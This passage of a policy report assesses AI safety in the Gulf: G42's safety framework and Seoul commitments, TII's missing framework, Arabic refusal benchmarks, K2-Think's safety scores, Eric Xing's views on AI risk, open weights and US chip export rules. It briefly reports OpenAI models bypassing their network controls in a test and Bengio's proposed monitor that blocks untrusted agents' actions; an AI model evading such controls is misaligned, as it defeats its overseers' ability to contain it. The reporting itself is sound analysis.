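- accountability
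- a process for updating the policy

METR found all nine elements on its list in G42's framework. In March 2025, the only other companies with all nine were Microsoft and the three whose policies the list was based on.

METR recorded only whether each element was present, so its reading shows that G42's framework is complete in outline, but not that each part is good. For instance, METR gave G42 credit for the timing of its evaluations, although the clause it quotes sets no fixed interval. Anthropic, by contrast, promised a full assessment whenever a model had become notably more capable, which it defined as a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements. METR's reading is also not fully independent, since G42 thanked both METR and SaferAI for supporting the framework's development.

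Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how much each company had promised. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company got 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the subject, 10% if it barely acknowledged it, 25% for partial treatment and 50% for moderate treatment with important gaps. Substantial, excellent and exemplary commitments got 75%, 90% and 100%. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The researchers weighted the criteria by importance within four areas and then counted each area equally.

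| Area | G42 | Anthropic | Median of 12 companies | Best promise from any company on each criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying risks | 17% | 26% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 18% | 21% | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 24% | 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 38% | 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 24% | 34% | 18% | 54% |

G42 came third, behind Anthropic and OpenAI (33%) and ahead of Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). All the scores would be poor as school marks, but the researchers deliberately used a demanding standard from industries with decades of experience. A company that matched its rivals' best commitment on every criterion would still score only 54%.

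### Why did G42 score as it did?

Governance explains most of G42's high rank. Averaging only the other three areas would put it fifth, behind OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

G42 scored 90% on the criterion for a management risk committee because of its governance board, while the median score was zero. It also scored 90% each for its annual external audits, its anonymous reporting, and its plans to share information with industry and the UAE government. It scored 10% or less for oversight by its directors and zero for a central risk department, though almost every other company also scored poorly on the last criterion.

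In risk analysis, G42 had the best score of the twelve (90%) for describing what its security should achieve at each level. But it scored below 10% for setting a risk tolerance, which is how much risk the company is willing to accept. Without one, it is hard to judge whether the safeguards are strong enough.

G42 scored no more than 25% for its policy on halting development, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI each got 50%. This seems harsh, as G42 wrote that development "must be paused" and xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily" shut a system down. G42 may have scored lower because its short rule omits how a pause would work and when the company would withdraw a model it had already released. The researchers criticised OpenAI for a similar gap.

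In the risk treatment category, G42 scored 50% for defining its deployment measures, which it described in detail for the first three levels but not for the fourth. It scored 25% for outside checks on whether those measures work, because the checks were optional. No company scored well on that criterion.

On risk identification, G42 was one of only three of the twelve companies to score above 10% for explaining why it had left some dangers out. Neither G42 nor any other company scored above 10% for looking for dangers that nobody has listed yet. G42 suggested that red-teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers, might reveal some, but it did not describe a process for finding them.

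### How much is third place worth?

The study discloses in its notes that it was carried out at SaferAI, which had helped G42 write its framework. This is a clear conflict of interest.

Besides possible favouritism, the criteria themselves are a problem, because they come from a risk management method whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the study. If SaferAI advised G42 according to its own idea of a good framework, the framework would naturally do well when SaferAI graded it, even if every grader was fair.

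The result still deserves some weight, because the researchers published their reasoning for every score so that others could check it, at least two people reviewed the scores, and 24% is a low mark. METR's survey, which used a simpler method, also found that G42's framework covered more ground than most. But G42 scored only three percentage points higher than Meta, and a few slightly generous scoring decisions could explain that gap. It is therefore safer to call G42's framework above average on paper than third best.

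The study scored companies' promises and did not check whether they kept them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledged this limit, giving the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model's abilities and tests) although it had promised to share its test results. They also did not judge whether a promised process was well designed, so a company could score well for promising an external audit and then hire a weak auditor.

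They also suggested that companies not at the frontier may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. For Anthropic or OpenAI, a promise to pause could mean losing ground to a rival within months. G42 gives up nothing by promising to pause a dangerous model as long as all its models are far below the threshold. But the audits, six-monthly reports and governance board take time and money even when the models are harmless, so whether G42 followed through on them is better evidence of its concern about catastrophic risk than the wording of its promise to pause.

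The promises are also difficult to enforce. A California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large frontier developer violates its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. The UAE has no known equivalent. Even without such a law, a published framework has some value because employees, customers and journalists can ask G42 whether it has kept specific commitments.

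### Has G42 revised the framework?

There is no sign that G42 has revised its framework. METR updated its survey in December 2025 and listed new versions of several policies, including those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It listed none for G42, whose framework still covered only the same two dangers. In May 2026 the framework's page on G42's website had no version number or notice of a revision. G42 could have replaced the document quietly, but it would probably have announced stronger safety rules.

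Some changes were due under G42's own plan, which had three phases. The first, a six-month phase ending in August 2025, was to cover "capability definitions". The second, with more red-teaming and monitoring, was to run until February 2026. G42 also promised an annual external review of whether the framework was still adequate, and the first was due around the same time.

Older frameworks are sometimes stronger than newer ones. Google DeepMind and xAI both made some of their commitments vaguer in 2025, according to Stelling and colleagues. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally and explained its reasons at length. Stelling and colleagues scored the earlier version, so Anthropic's 34% does not reflect this change. G42's published framework still includes a promise to pause, so it is firmer on this point than Anthropic's current policy.

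The lack of a revision matters more for autonomy because G42's directors later made a promise about AI agents, and OpenAI disclosed that its models had bypassed their controls in a test. G42 had already named autonomous operation as a possible addition. The governance board would have to propose making it a third threshold, and the Executive Leadership Committee would have to approve the change.

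## Have G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute kept their Seoul promises?

G42 published its safety framework on time and later issued a transparency report. The report contains no results from tests for dangerous abilities, and it is unclear whether there has been any outside audit. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) missed the deadline for a framework and had not published one by December 2025, according to METR. TII's best defence is that the promises cover only frontier models, which it does not build. That is a good reason to skip expensive tests, but a weaker reason not to publish a policy.

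### What did the two organisations accept?

G42 and TII signed the same text as OpenAI, Google and twelve other companies. AGORA, a database of AI policies, reproduces it as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, to monitor how close its models came to them, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. It also agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds.

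The companies also promised to explain how they had chosen their thresholds and to report publicly on how they were carrying out the commitments. They may withhold details if publishing them would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighs the benefit to society. The text sets no penalties for breaking the commitments.

G42's framework sets thresholds, so it broadly does what the signatories promised. But its wording is weaker than the promise in the extreme case, because it requires G42 only to restrict the deployment of a dangerous model, not to withhold the model completely.

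Under the Seoul text, a company's thresholds should also "align with relevant international agreements" to which its home government is party. G42 has no threshold for chemical weapons or the evasion of human oversight, although both are in the statement that the UAE joined the next day. A non-binding statement may not count as an agreement, so the omission is better described as a gap than as a broken promise.

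### G42's record

| What G42 promised | Due | What is publicly known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A safety framework | Paris summit, February 2025 | Published on 6 February 2025 |
| Phase 1: governance, basic security, definitions of dangerous abilities | August 2025 | Committees described in October 2025; no new definitions |
| Phase 2: wider safeguards, red-teaming, monitoring | February 2026 | Red-teaming required by October 2025; no results in that month's report |
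| Phase 3: continuous improvement, outside collaboration | From February 2026 | Too vague to check |
| A yearly outside review | First due around February 2026 | Outcome unknown |
| A yearly transparency report | First due by February 2026 | Published in October 2025; no second edition known |
| The X-Risks Leaderboard, a public ranking of models by risk | Launched in February 2025 | Unclear whether it is still online |

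G42 wrote the three phases so loosely that it could hardly fail to meet them. For example, it never specified which models it would red-team in the second phase or how many exercises it would hold. The governance part of the first phase is the easiest to check, because G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes the company's committees at length.

According to this account, every AI project at G42 has to pass two reviews. Before development starts, the project team assesses the risks and a committee decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, and the team cannot reduce them, the project does not go ahead. The second review, which includes red-teaming, comes before release. G42 also requires tests by an independent team for frontier models and other high-risk cases. This is a sensible way to carry out the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model that is too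 dangerous, and the first review comes early enough to stop a project before G42 has spent much on it.

The report does not show how often G42 has used this process. G42 wrote that 92% of its full-time employees had completed a basic AI course and that 130 annotators were working in a training scheme for Emiratis, but not how many models it had assessed or how many projects it had changed or stopped. The number of stopped projects would be especially useful, because cancelling a profitable project costs a company more than sending staff on a course.

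G42's new executive council, its highest body for responsible AI, had terms of reference and was "ready to actively engage", which suggests that it had not begun work two months after the first phase ended.

The body in charge of frontier models seems to have changed as well. The framework gives this job to the Frontier AI Governance Board, which had four named members. The October report instead describes a committee for frontier models and "sensitive use cases". It gives the committee slightly different names in different places and does not list its members. G42 may have just renamed the board and given it more work, but the signatories had promised to explain changes in their approach through public updates, and G42 did not explain this one.

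### Are there any test results?

When it published the framework, G42 promised a transparency report "sharing key safety insights and risk assessments". The report describes how the company assesses risk, but it includes no assessment of any particular model and no results from tests of whether models can help with biological weapons or automated cyberattacks.

G42 came closest in a short passage on new benchmarks for "complex and adversarial scenarios", such as misinformation and security-related prompts. G42 described this work as still developing. Most of the other tests in the report measure accuracy, bias, clinical safety or the quality of a model's Arabic. These matter more than catastrophic risk to most of G42's customers, and a company that sells AI to hospitals would be negligent not to test for them.

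G42 has a reason to withhold detailed results, since a list of the biology questions a model answers well could help people who want to cause harm. But it could publish a summary without that risk, naming the outside model it used for comparison and giving both scores for each release it presumed harmless.

It is unclear whether G42 has done this for any model it or its subsidiaries have released since February 2025. Such results would normally appear in a model card, and in October 2025 G42 was still adding responsible-AI information to its cards. It had also set up an internal repository to record the tests and risk assessments of every model it develops, so it may have unpublished results.

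In its transparency report, G42 also repeated its press release's mistaken claim that the framework had a threshold for "autonomous decision-making risks". One mistaken press release could be carelessness, but a repeated error about the company's own safety policy is harder to dismiss. Either nobody checked the claim against the framework, or G42 has an internal version that the public has not seen.

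### Have the audits and later reports appeared?

In October 2025, G42 wrote about external audits in the future tense. This was not a breach, because the framework was eight months old and its first yearly review was not yet due. It is unclear whether the review had taken place by February 2026. G42 never clearly promised to publish the auditors' findings, so the lack of published findings does not prove that there was no audit, but outsiders cannot give G42 credit for one.

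The same uncertainty now applies to the transparency report. G42 planned to update it annually, so the second edition would be due around October 2026. In April, G42's website still had only the 2025 report, as expected. No later edition appears to be available, but a delay of several weeks would not mean much.

G42 still talks publicly about AI safety. In February 2026, it cited the framework, the transparency report and a "Responsible AI Compendium" as signs of its leadership. It also said it had taken part in the Bletchley Declaration, although governments, not companies, joined that declaration. In July, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) listed Sreejith Balakrishnan of G42, along with people from South Korea's AI safety institute and several research and campaign groups. The listing is a small sign that G42 still takes part in international discussions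 of AI safety, but it doesn't show how the company tests its models.

### What happened to the X-Risks Leaderboard?

Alongside its framework, G42 launched the X-Risks Leaderboard, an open platform for measuring the risks of AI models in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. The platform was built on safety tests from G42's subsidiary Inception. It covered chemistry, although the framework has no threshold for chemical risks.

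A public ranking could have been G42's most useful contribution. If it included G42's own models, outsiders could have checked whether those models really scored below ones known to be safe. Small developers without biologists on staff could also have used the ranking.

It is unclear whether anyone still maintains the X-Risks leaderboard. In the October 2025 report, the section on G42's role in independent evaluation covers the MEDIC leaderboard for medical models and the AraGen leaderboard for Arabic ones, but not X-Risks. The omission is surprising because G42 had presented X-Risks only eight months earlier as the way to put its framework into practice.

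Inception has kept other rankings going. Its *Arabic-Leaderboards* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face was still running in December 2025, with results updated about four months earlier. X-Risks may have moved to another site or become an internal tool. G42 could also have had a good reason to close it, because a public ranking of models by their knowledge of dangerous biology shows attackers which one to use. If so, the company could explain that without revealing anything sensitive.

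### TII's missing framework

TII's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, welcomed the commitments when they came out in May 2024. According to The National's *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge* (2024), she called the institute a "firm believer" in trusted and secure AI and said it was committed to making its models open-source.

These two aims can conflict, because TII cannot recall a Falcon model after publishing its weights. A written threshold would therefore be more useful to TII than to a developer that keeps its weights private.

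TII did not publish a framework by the deadline. METR counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the Paris summit, and none was TII's. The count was still twelve in December 2025, when Stelling and colleagues assessed the same twelve companies. Their study refers readers to METR for a list of frameworks, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without a framework: TII, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI, and two companies that signed later, 01.AI and Minimax. Of the 16 original signatories, ten had published a framework and four, including TII, had not. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

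It is unclear whether TII has published a framework since. If it has, it did so at least ten months late. TII may also have tested Falcon models for dangerous abilities without having a framework. METR's list would not show such tests, because it covers company policies and not tests of individual models.

### Do the promises apply to developers behind the frontier?

The signatories defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", and said that every reference to models in the commitments meant frontier models only. Neither G42 nor TII has built a model that meets this definition. TII could therefore argue that the thresholds apply to none of its models.

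The argument even has some force against the duty to publish. The companies promised to develop their frontier models responsibly and to "demonstrate how they have achieved this" with a framework, so a developer with no frontier models has nothing to demonstrate. On this strict reading, TII broke no promise, and G42 did more than it had to.

But the same reading would make TII's signature almost meaningless. The organisers announced TII as one of 16 companies making commitments, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* named it among the key developers of frontier models. TII accepted the favourable publicity. If it believed the promises did not yet apply to it, it could have said so in a paragraph on its website before the Paris summit.

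Signatories also agreed to assess risks before releasing a model and, as appropriate, before and during training. A developer that writes its thresholds only after building a frontier model has therefore waited too long, particularly if it normally publishes the weights.

Other companies behind the frontier, including G42 and Magic, have published safety policies. METR has also written a model text, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, that TII could have used as a starting point.

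If TII has not run costly biological tests on small Falcon models, the strict reading is therefore a reasonable defence, but it does not justify having no public plan for a more capable model.

TII's failure to publish is also better evidence about Abu Dhabi's government than G42's record is. G42 has private shareholders, including Microsoft, and its framework may partly reflect what they wanted. TII belongs to a government research council whose board the crown prince chairs, so the government could easily have told it to write a framework.

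## What safety research is done at Gulf universities and institutes?

Gulf researchers have built useful tests of how language models answer harmful requests, especially in Arabic. Much less of their known work deals with dangerous capabilities or loss of control. Eric Xing, the president of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), has publicly rejected the idea that AI threatens humanity. MBZUAI and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) publish the weights of many of their models.

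### What do MBZUAI and TII work on?

MBZUAI is mostly a graduate school. By mid-2024 it had 80 faculty members and 200 researchers, and they and its students had produced more than 300 peer-reviewed papers, according to *The Future of AI in the GCC Post-NPM Landscape* (2025). Eric Xing, a longtime professor at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, moved to Abu Dhabi in 2020 to lead the university. Goldman (2025), in *What Eric Xing’s Abu Dhabi project says about the next phase*, quotes him calling it "Bell Labs plus a university", a reference to the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T.

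The university's early language models included Jais, an open Arabic model. In September 2025 it released K2-Think, a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *K2-Think*, built the model from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained it on worked solutions, then rewarded it for correct answers to about 92,000 problems whose answers a computer could check. When someone asks K2-Think a question, a second model drafts a plan, K2-Think writes three answers, and another model picks the best.

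K2-Think answered 68% of the questions correctly on four sets of competition maths problems. OpenAI's much larger open model, GPT-OSS 120B, scored 67%, and GPT-5, then OpenAI's best, scored 80%. This was a good result for a small model, though some way behind the frontier even then.

Xing's own priority is world models, which predict how an environment will change when something acts on it. One might predict what happens to a stack of boxes when a robot pulls out the bottom one. Xing thinks a model cannot learn to make these predictions from text alone. "People cannot learn how to swim by reading a book", he said in an interview that MBZUAI's *Beyond language* (2026) summarised.

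MBZUAI introduced its world model, PAN, in November 2025. *PAN* (2025) tested whether the model simulated actions correctly, whether its simulations stayed coherent over many steps, and whether it helped an AI agent make better plans. These tests measured how well the model works, not whether an agent that plans better would be harder to control.

Besides developing the Falcon models, TII does research on cryptography and secure systems, which can help protect private data and model weights.

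### How do researchers test for harmful answers?

MBZUAI researchers helped create one of the first open tests of whether language models refuse harmful requests. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) designed *Do-Not-Answer* to let developers check a model's safeguards at low cost. The dataset has 939 requests that a responsible model should decline. *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024) counts 243 about malicious uses, 248 about private or safety-critical information, 176 about discrimination and offensive language, and 117 about harm from the conversation itself, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. The rest concern misinformation.

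The researchers put these requests to six popular models and sorted the answers into six types: the model refused, disputed the request, gave two points of view, answered with a warning, said it did not know, or simply did what the user asked. They then trained small programs to judge the answers automatically, with results comparable to those of GPT-4, so a developer with little money could repeat the test often.

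Wang and colleagues introduced their work by citing the need to find "dangerous capabilities", but a refusal test measures whether a model agrees to help, not how much help it could give. A weak model that tries to answer a question about pathogens may still be harmless.

A year later, Ashraf, Wang and colleagues (2024) published an Arabic successor, *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation*. They wanted to test safeguards in Arabic because an earlier study had found that models often gave less safe and less accurate answers in that language. They took 2,726 questions from a Chinese version of Do-Not-Answer, translated them into English and then Arabic, and replaced Chinese names, places and events with Arab ones.

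They then wrote 1,024 direct questions on subjects sensitive in the Arab world. For each, they added a version that disguised the risk and a harmless version that kept the sensitive words. The harmless versions show whether a model refuses too much. The full set has 5,799 questions, and the team tested five models on it, including Jais and GPT-4o.

The researchers judged answers on controversial subjects from the viewpoints of both a government and its opposition. When they asked Jais whether the Lebanese government was ignoring corruption for personal gain, Jais denied it and described the government's efforts against corruption. The answer counted as safe from the government's viewpoint and unsafe from the opposition's. This is a candid method for a state-funded university in Abu Dhabi, because it treats the government's idea of a safe answer as only one of two.

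The five models differed substantially in how safely they answered. But more than half of the questions concern regional sensitivities, including 1,101 about politics, while 734 concern malicious uses of any kind. A developer could therefore raise a model's score by making it more careful about politics without making it less useful to an attacker.

*SalamahBench* (2026), a newer Arabic safety test, identifies two other limits. The dataset does not record which dialect each question is in, and people in different Arab communities disagree about which subjects are harmful.

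This research has influenced products. The developers of Jais used Do-Not-Answer to help train the model to refuse harmful requests, according to Ashraf and colleagues, and added filters for hate speech. Because Jais was trained with Do-Not-Answer, the dataset is no longer a fair test of the model.

Other Gulf institutes work on similar problems. TII researchers built AlGhafa, a benchmark for Arabic models that includes tests for social bias. At the Qatar Computing Research Institute, Hamdy Mubarak and colleagues have worked on detecting offensive language and adult content in Arabic. King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia helped develop AceGPT, an open model adapted to Arab culture. Ashraf and colleagues called AceGPT's safety "questionable" because nobody had evaluated its reasoning and bias thoroughly.

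Developers elsewhere have often neglected these harms, which most users of Arabic chatbots are far more likely to encounter than a catastrophe. The work also gives researchers skills they would need to test more dangerous models in Arabic.

### How safe was K2-Think?

K2-Think's developers published the results of their own safety tests, including the bad ones. They took 100 cases from each of 23 public tests and reported a score between 0 and 1 for how safely the model behaved. They then averaged the scores in four areas:

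| Area | Average | Best single test | Worst single test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing dangerous or harmful requests | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Staying safe through a long conversation | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Cybersecurity and data protection | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| Resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| Overall | 0.75 | | |

Cheng and colleagues described K2-Think's overall score as a solid baseline. That score weights each area equally, so good results on conversational behavior offset poor results on cybersecurity. Equal weighting may be reasonable for judging an ordinary chatbot, but it obscures the model's score of only 0.47 on requests for help with cyberattacks, the figure that matters most for catastrophic risk. With 100 cases, chance could shift that figure by about 0.10 in either direction, but it would still be low.

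The model was weaker at coding than GPT-5, so its advice was probably of limited use to skilled attackers. The same score would be much more worrying in a stronger model.

K2-Think's developers promised to improve its weak areas in its "public facing deployment", meaning the version on their own website. But the model was released openly, and those improvements cannot reach copies that other people have already downloaded. Outside researchers have also found weaknesses in the safeguards of Gulf models.

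Even so, MBZUAI gave outsiders more to examine than G42 did in its transparency report, which included no results from tests for dangerous abilities. Readers can see where K2-Think failed and ask whether its successors do better.

### Is there research on dangerous capabilities or loss of control?

Do-Not-Answer, its Arabic successor and the K2-Think tests do not measure how much a model could help someone build a weapon. Measuring this would require in-depth tests like the ones G42 has promised.

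MBZUAI's research on world models may be the most relevant work on loss of control, although its main purpose is to make AI better at planning. *PAN 2* (2026) recommends keeping a world model separate from the agents that use it. If developers train the two together, the world model's predictions may drift towards whatever suits the agent, which the paper calls "wishful simulation". For example, a delivery robot rewarded for predicting short journeys might learn to predict that every door will be open.

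This resembles a safety proposal from Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report. He described it in January 2026 on a panel with Xing at the World Economic Forum in Davos, which Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026) transcribed. The system would be trained to make honest predictions regardless of whom they help, as a law of physics does. It could estimate whether an untrusted agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the danger was too high.

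An accurate world model, kept separate from the agent, could do part of that job. But the same model would make the agent better at pursuing its own plans, including ones its operators do not want. PAN's effect on safety therefore depends on whether developers use it to check agents or only to make them more capable.

In April 2024 MBZUAI also hosted a talk by Adel Bibi, an outside researcher, on making language models robust, aligned and fair, including the theoretical limits of one alignment method. MBZUAI's *AI Safety Research* (2024) announced the event. The lecture suggests interest in the subject but is not evidence of a research programme.

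EA NYU Abu Dhabi, a student group, looked for people working on technical AI safety in the UAE and could not identify any. Its guide, *Technical AI Safety in the United Arab Emirates*, advised those who wanted such a career to consider a doctorate abroad. The guide is undated and relies on figures from 2021, which predate MBZUAI's work on refusals, so its finding is too old to describe the country now.

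### Why does Eric Xing reject existential risk?

Xing held his views on AI risk before the UAE invested in frontier developers, so he was not just repeating the position that Emirati officials took in 2026. In 2021 he worried that "monster models" were getting too big too quickly but did not expect AI to become intent on killing people, according to Wired Middle East's *The head of Abu Dhabi’s AI university wants to defuse a tech* (2021).

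Xing, who heads a state-funded university, made his fullest case in an essay for the World Economic Forum on 12 November 2023. *The RenAIssance* (Xing, 2023) compared claims of an existential threat to science fiction and accused "AI doomers" of "panicking publics and governments as recently seen at Bletchley". The UAE had endorsed the concern less than two weeks earlier by joining the Bletchley Declaration.

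His main argument is that AI would need several unlikely breakthroughs to threaten humanity. A chatbot would have to become as capable as a person, then far more capable, gain consciousness and the ability to reproduce, and then turn against people. He compared this reasoning to seeing a bicycle get faster and concluding that it will eventually fly. In his view, no technology improves indefinitely, because physical laws, energy and the method itself limit its progress.

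The comparison is a fair warning against treating a few years' progress as proof of what comes next. But some steps in his argument are unnecessary. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, describes a common argument that a superintelligent AI could be dangerous without being conscious, having a body or resembling a human mind. The OpenAI models that bypassed their network controls in a 2026 test did not need to be conscious to do so. Progress must also slow down at some point, but we can't infer from that how capable AI will be by then.

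At Davos, Xing relied more on an argument about what he called checkpoints. Anyone can read how a nuclear bomb works, he said, but building one requires materials and laboratories that governments control. He argued that AI is only software and has to get out of the computer before it can do physical harm. When Bengio replied that humans could act on the AI's behalf, and that robots eventually would too, Xing answered that humans also face checkpoints.

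Xing is right that information alone rarely causes a disaster, but his argument is much weaker for cyberattacks because computers already run power grids and hospitals. On the panel, the historian Yuval Noah Harari called the financial system an ideal playground for AI because it consists entirely of information, so an AI could take it over without any physical skills.

Checkpoints also have to keep up with the technology. If a model makes it easier to design a pathogen, governments may need stricter controls on laboratories and suppliers. Xing's argument therefore supports building more checkpoints, including tests before release, at least as much as it justifies calm.

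He also argued at Davos that today's AI is fragile and primitive, because removing one machine from a cluster can crash the whole system and models do not learn from their conversations as people do. He doubted that "a system of that kind of dumbness" could become superintelligent and attack humanity. But a flaw in the training hardware does not make the finished model harmless, and unreliable software can do great damage if people depend on it.

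He also compared AI to a virus that society learns to live with, accepting "some risks, some casualties" as it grows stronger. The comparison is reasonable for scams or lost jobs, but not for a disaster from which a society could not recover.

In other respects, Xing and Bengio agree more than the 2023 essay suggests. Xing criticised developers who train a system entirely on its own internal representations before checking it against the real world, partly because this gives people too few points at which to see and control the risks. Near the end of the session, he asked Bengio whether the answer was to stop building such systems or to measure the risk carefully. Bengio wanted continuous risk measurement along with technical and social safeguards, and Xing replied "Absolutely".

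Xing also thinks that regulation mainly benefits large technology companies, because smaller developers and open-source projects find it harder to pay for compliance. This is a serious objection to badly designed rules, and Bengio also worries about the concentration of power, but it is not evidence that the danger is small. MBZUAI also has an interest here, because such rules could affect it as an open-source developer.

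### Should developers publish model weights?

Xing sees publishing models as a normal part of science that lets other people study, use and improve them. He argues that keeping models closed would not prevent misuse, and he asked the Davos audience whether they would feel safer with only one car maker in the world.

He is also open about the political benefits. He told Goldman that open-source AI puts pressure on closed systems, and he presented MBZUAI as part of the UAE's effort to build "soft power", or influence through attraction. He has described the university as an ambassador for American research norms in the Middle East.

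Openness has good reasons behind it besides prestige. Safety researchers can look inside an open model, and a hospital can run one without sending patients' records to a foreign company. Yejin Choi, a Stanford professor on the Davos panel, argued that sharing also lets countries and organisations without huge data centres build models for their own needs. Bengio agreed that the open models available at the time did more good than harm and helped safety research.

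He objected to releasing what may come later. He said a biologist who found the genetic sequence of a virus that could kill half the planet should not publish it, and that the same would apply to an AI system that could produce such sequences. The car makers in Xing's comparison can recall a dangerous car, but a developer cannot recall weights once they are released. A company that keeps its model on its own servers cannot stop all misuse, but it can watch for it, suspend accounts and fix weaknesses.

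K2-Think illustrates both a benefit and a risk of open weights. MBZUAI could build a strong reasoning model cheaply by starting from Qwen, an open-weight model that Alibaba had not tuned for reasoning. A university would have found this far harder without open weights. But outsiders can also greatly improve a model after its release, so a developer who tests only the original version may underestimate what the model will eventually be able to do.

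The danger of releasing a model also depends on whether equally capable ones are already free to download. If they are, one more from Abu Dhabi adds little risk, which probably justified releasing K2-Think and most Falcon models. Deciding when to stop releasing weights is harder. TII had not published a safety framework by December 2025, and the K2-Think paper does not set a capability level at which MBZUAI would keep the weights private.

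### Who else works on AI safety in the UAE?

Just before the Paris summit in February 2025, G42, Microsoft and MBZUAI launched the Responsible AI Future Foundation to promote responsible AI in the Middle East and the Global South. *Abu Dhabi’s G42 and Microsoft launch Responsible AI Foundation* (Rose, 2025) reports that the foundation planned to employ 15 of MBZUAI's research professors and write guidance for energy, finance and health. Its research was to include methods for AI safety, according to Gulf Today's *G42 Microsoft launch Responsible AI Foundation in the Middle East* (2025).

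Fifteen professors could do a lot of useful testing. But Inception, a G42 subsidiary that develops models, was to lead the programme, so the foundation would not be a very independent judge of G42's products. It is unclear what the foundation has produced since the launch.

New York University Abu Dhabi hosted the three-day Summit 333 for AI Safety in November 2025, with part of the last day at MBZUAI. In the opening keynote, Saeed Aldhaheri of the University of Dubai called for AI built on ethics, transparency and trust, according to Ibrahim (2025), *Summit 333 in Abu Dhabi highlights need for AI literacy, clearer safeguards*.

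A local group, AI Safety UAE, is more directly concerned with advanced AI. It holds monthly meetings in Dubai for people working on technical alignment, governance and related subjects, according to its *UAE AI Safety Community Meetup*. It also runs a free eight-week course, based on a French organisation's textbook, for at most ten people at a time, according to its *Literacy Working Group*. An evening of talks presented by BlueDot Impact, which offers training for careers in AI safety, drew 167 people.

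The group takes a broad view of safety. Its January 2026 meeting was about children who use AI for homework and chat. In July it joined the Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence, a government body, for a session on using AI agents safely. The government plans to rely heavily on such agents, and the centre is among those responsible for their safe use.

The most ambitious local proposal comes from MBRSG, Dubai's school of government, which has argued that the UAE should set up an AI safety institute. The institute would do advanced security research, develop ways to verify what AI systems do, and help countries coordinate their work. The school also argued that the institute would protect the UAE's investments in AI and fit the security obligations that come with American technology.

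## What must Gulf buyers do to get American AI chips?

Saudi and Qatari companies need a US export licence to receive the most advanced American AI chips. G42 and the UAE government have not needed one since July 2026, but G42's exemption will lapse in April 2027 unless G42 becomes an American company or wins a new approval. Gulf buyers also have to keep the chips away from Chinese companies, and the UAE has promised to match its data centres at home with investment in American ones. The US government has never published the detailed security conditions it set when approving large sales to G42 and Humain in 2025.

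### How does an export licence work?

The seller, not the buyer, applies for the export licence. An American company that wants to ship a controlled chip to Riyadh applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, and names the buyer and the final users. BIS can refuse the licence, grant it, or grant it with conditions, such as guards at the data centre or regular reports on where the chips are.

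Whether the seller needs a licence depends on the chip's performance, destination, user and purpose. BIS sorts countries into groups to decide this. The AI chip controls cover countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and those in Country Group D:4, which exists because of concerns about missile technology. The Gulf states came under the controls partly through D:4, which included the UAE until July 2026 and still includes Saudi Arabia and Qatar.

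Export controls still apply after a licensed chip is delivered, so a Gulf buyer needs permission to send it to another country or transfer it to another company in the same country.

BIS decided in 2009 that cloud computing was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent the use of one in a third country, unless the licence for that chip forbade it.

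### The 2023 controls and Microsoft's investment in G42

The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the rules and extended them to countries including the UAE. According to *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025), the concern was that China might get the chips through intermediaries.

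G42's links to the Chinese equipment maker Huawei were an obvious worry. G42 cut its business ties with Chinese firms in November 2023, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). Hawkins and colleagues report that G42 agreed to divest from Huawei so that Microsoft could invest $1.5 billion in it.

Microsoft and G42 announced that investment in April 2024, along with a binding agreement that gave security assurances to the US and UAE governments. The agreement's text does not appear to be public. The deal gave Microsoft a seat on G42's board, and Microsoft risked losing its own reputation and export licences if G42 misused the technology.

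Some Pentagon officials still doubted that G42 would separate completely from China. John Moolenaar, the top Republican on the House committee on China, was asking for "verifiable guardrails" a year later. G42 nevertheless obtained licences for some Nvidia chips during the Biden administration, according to Semafor.

### The quotas of January 2025

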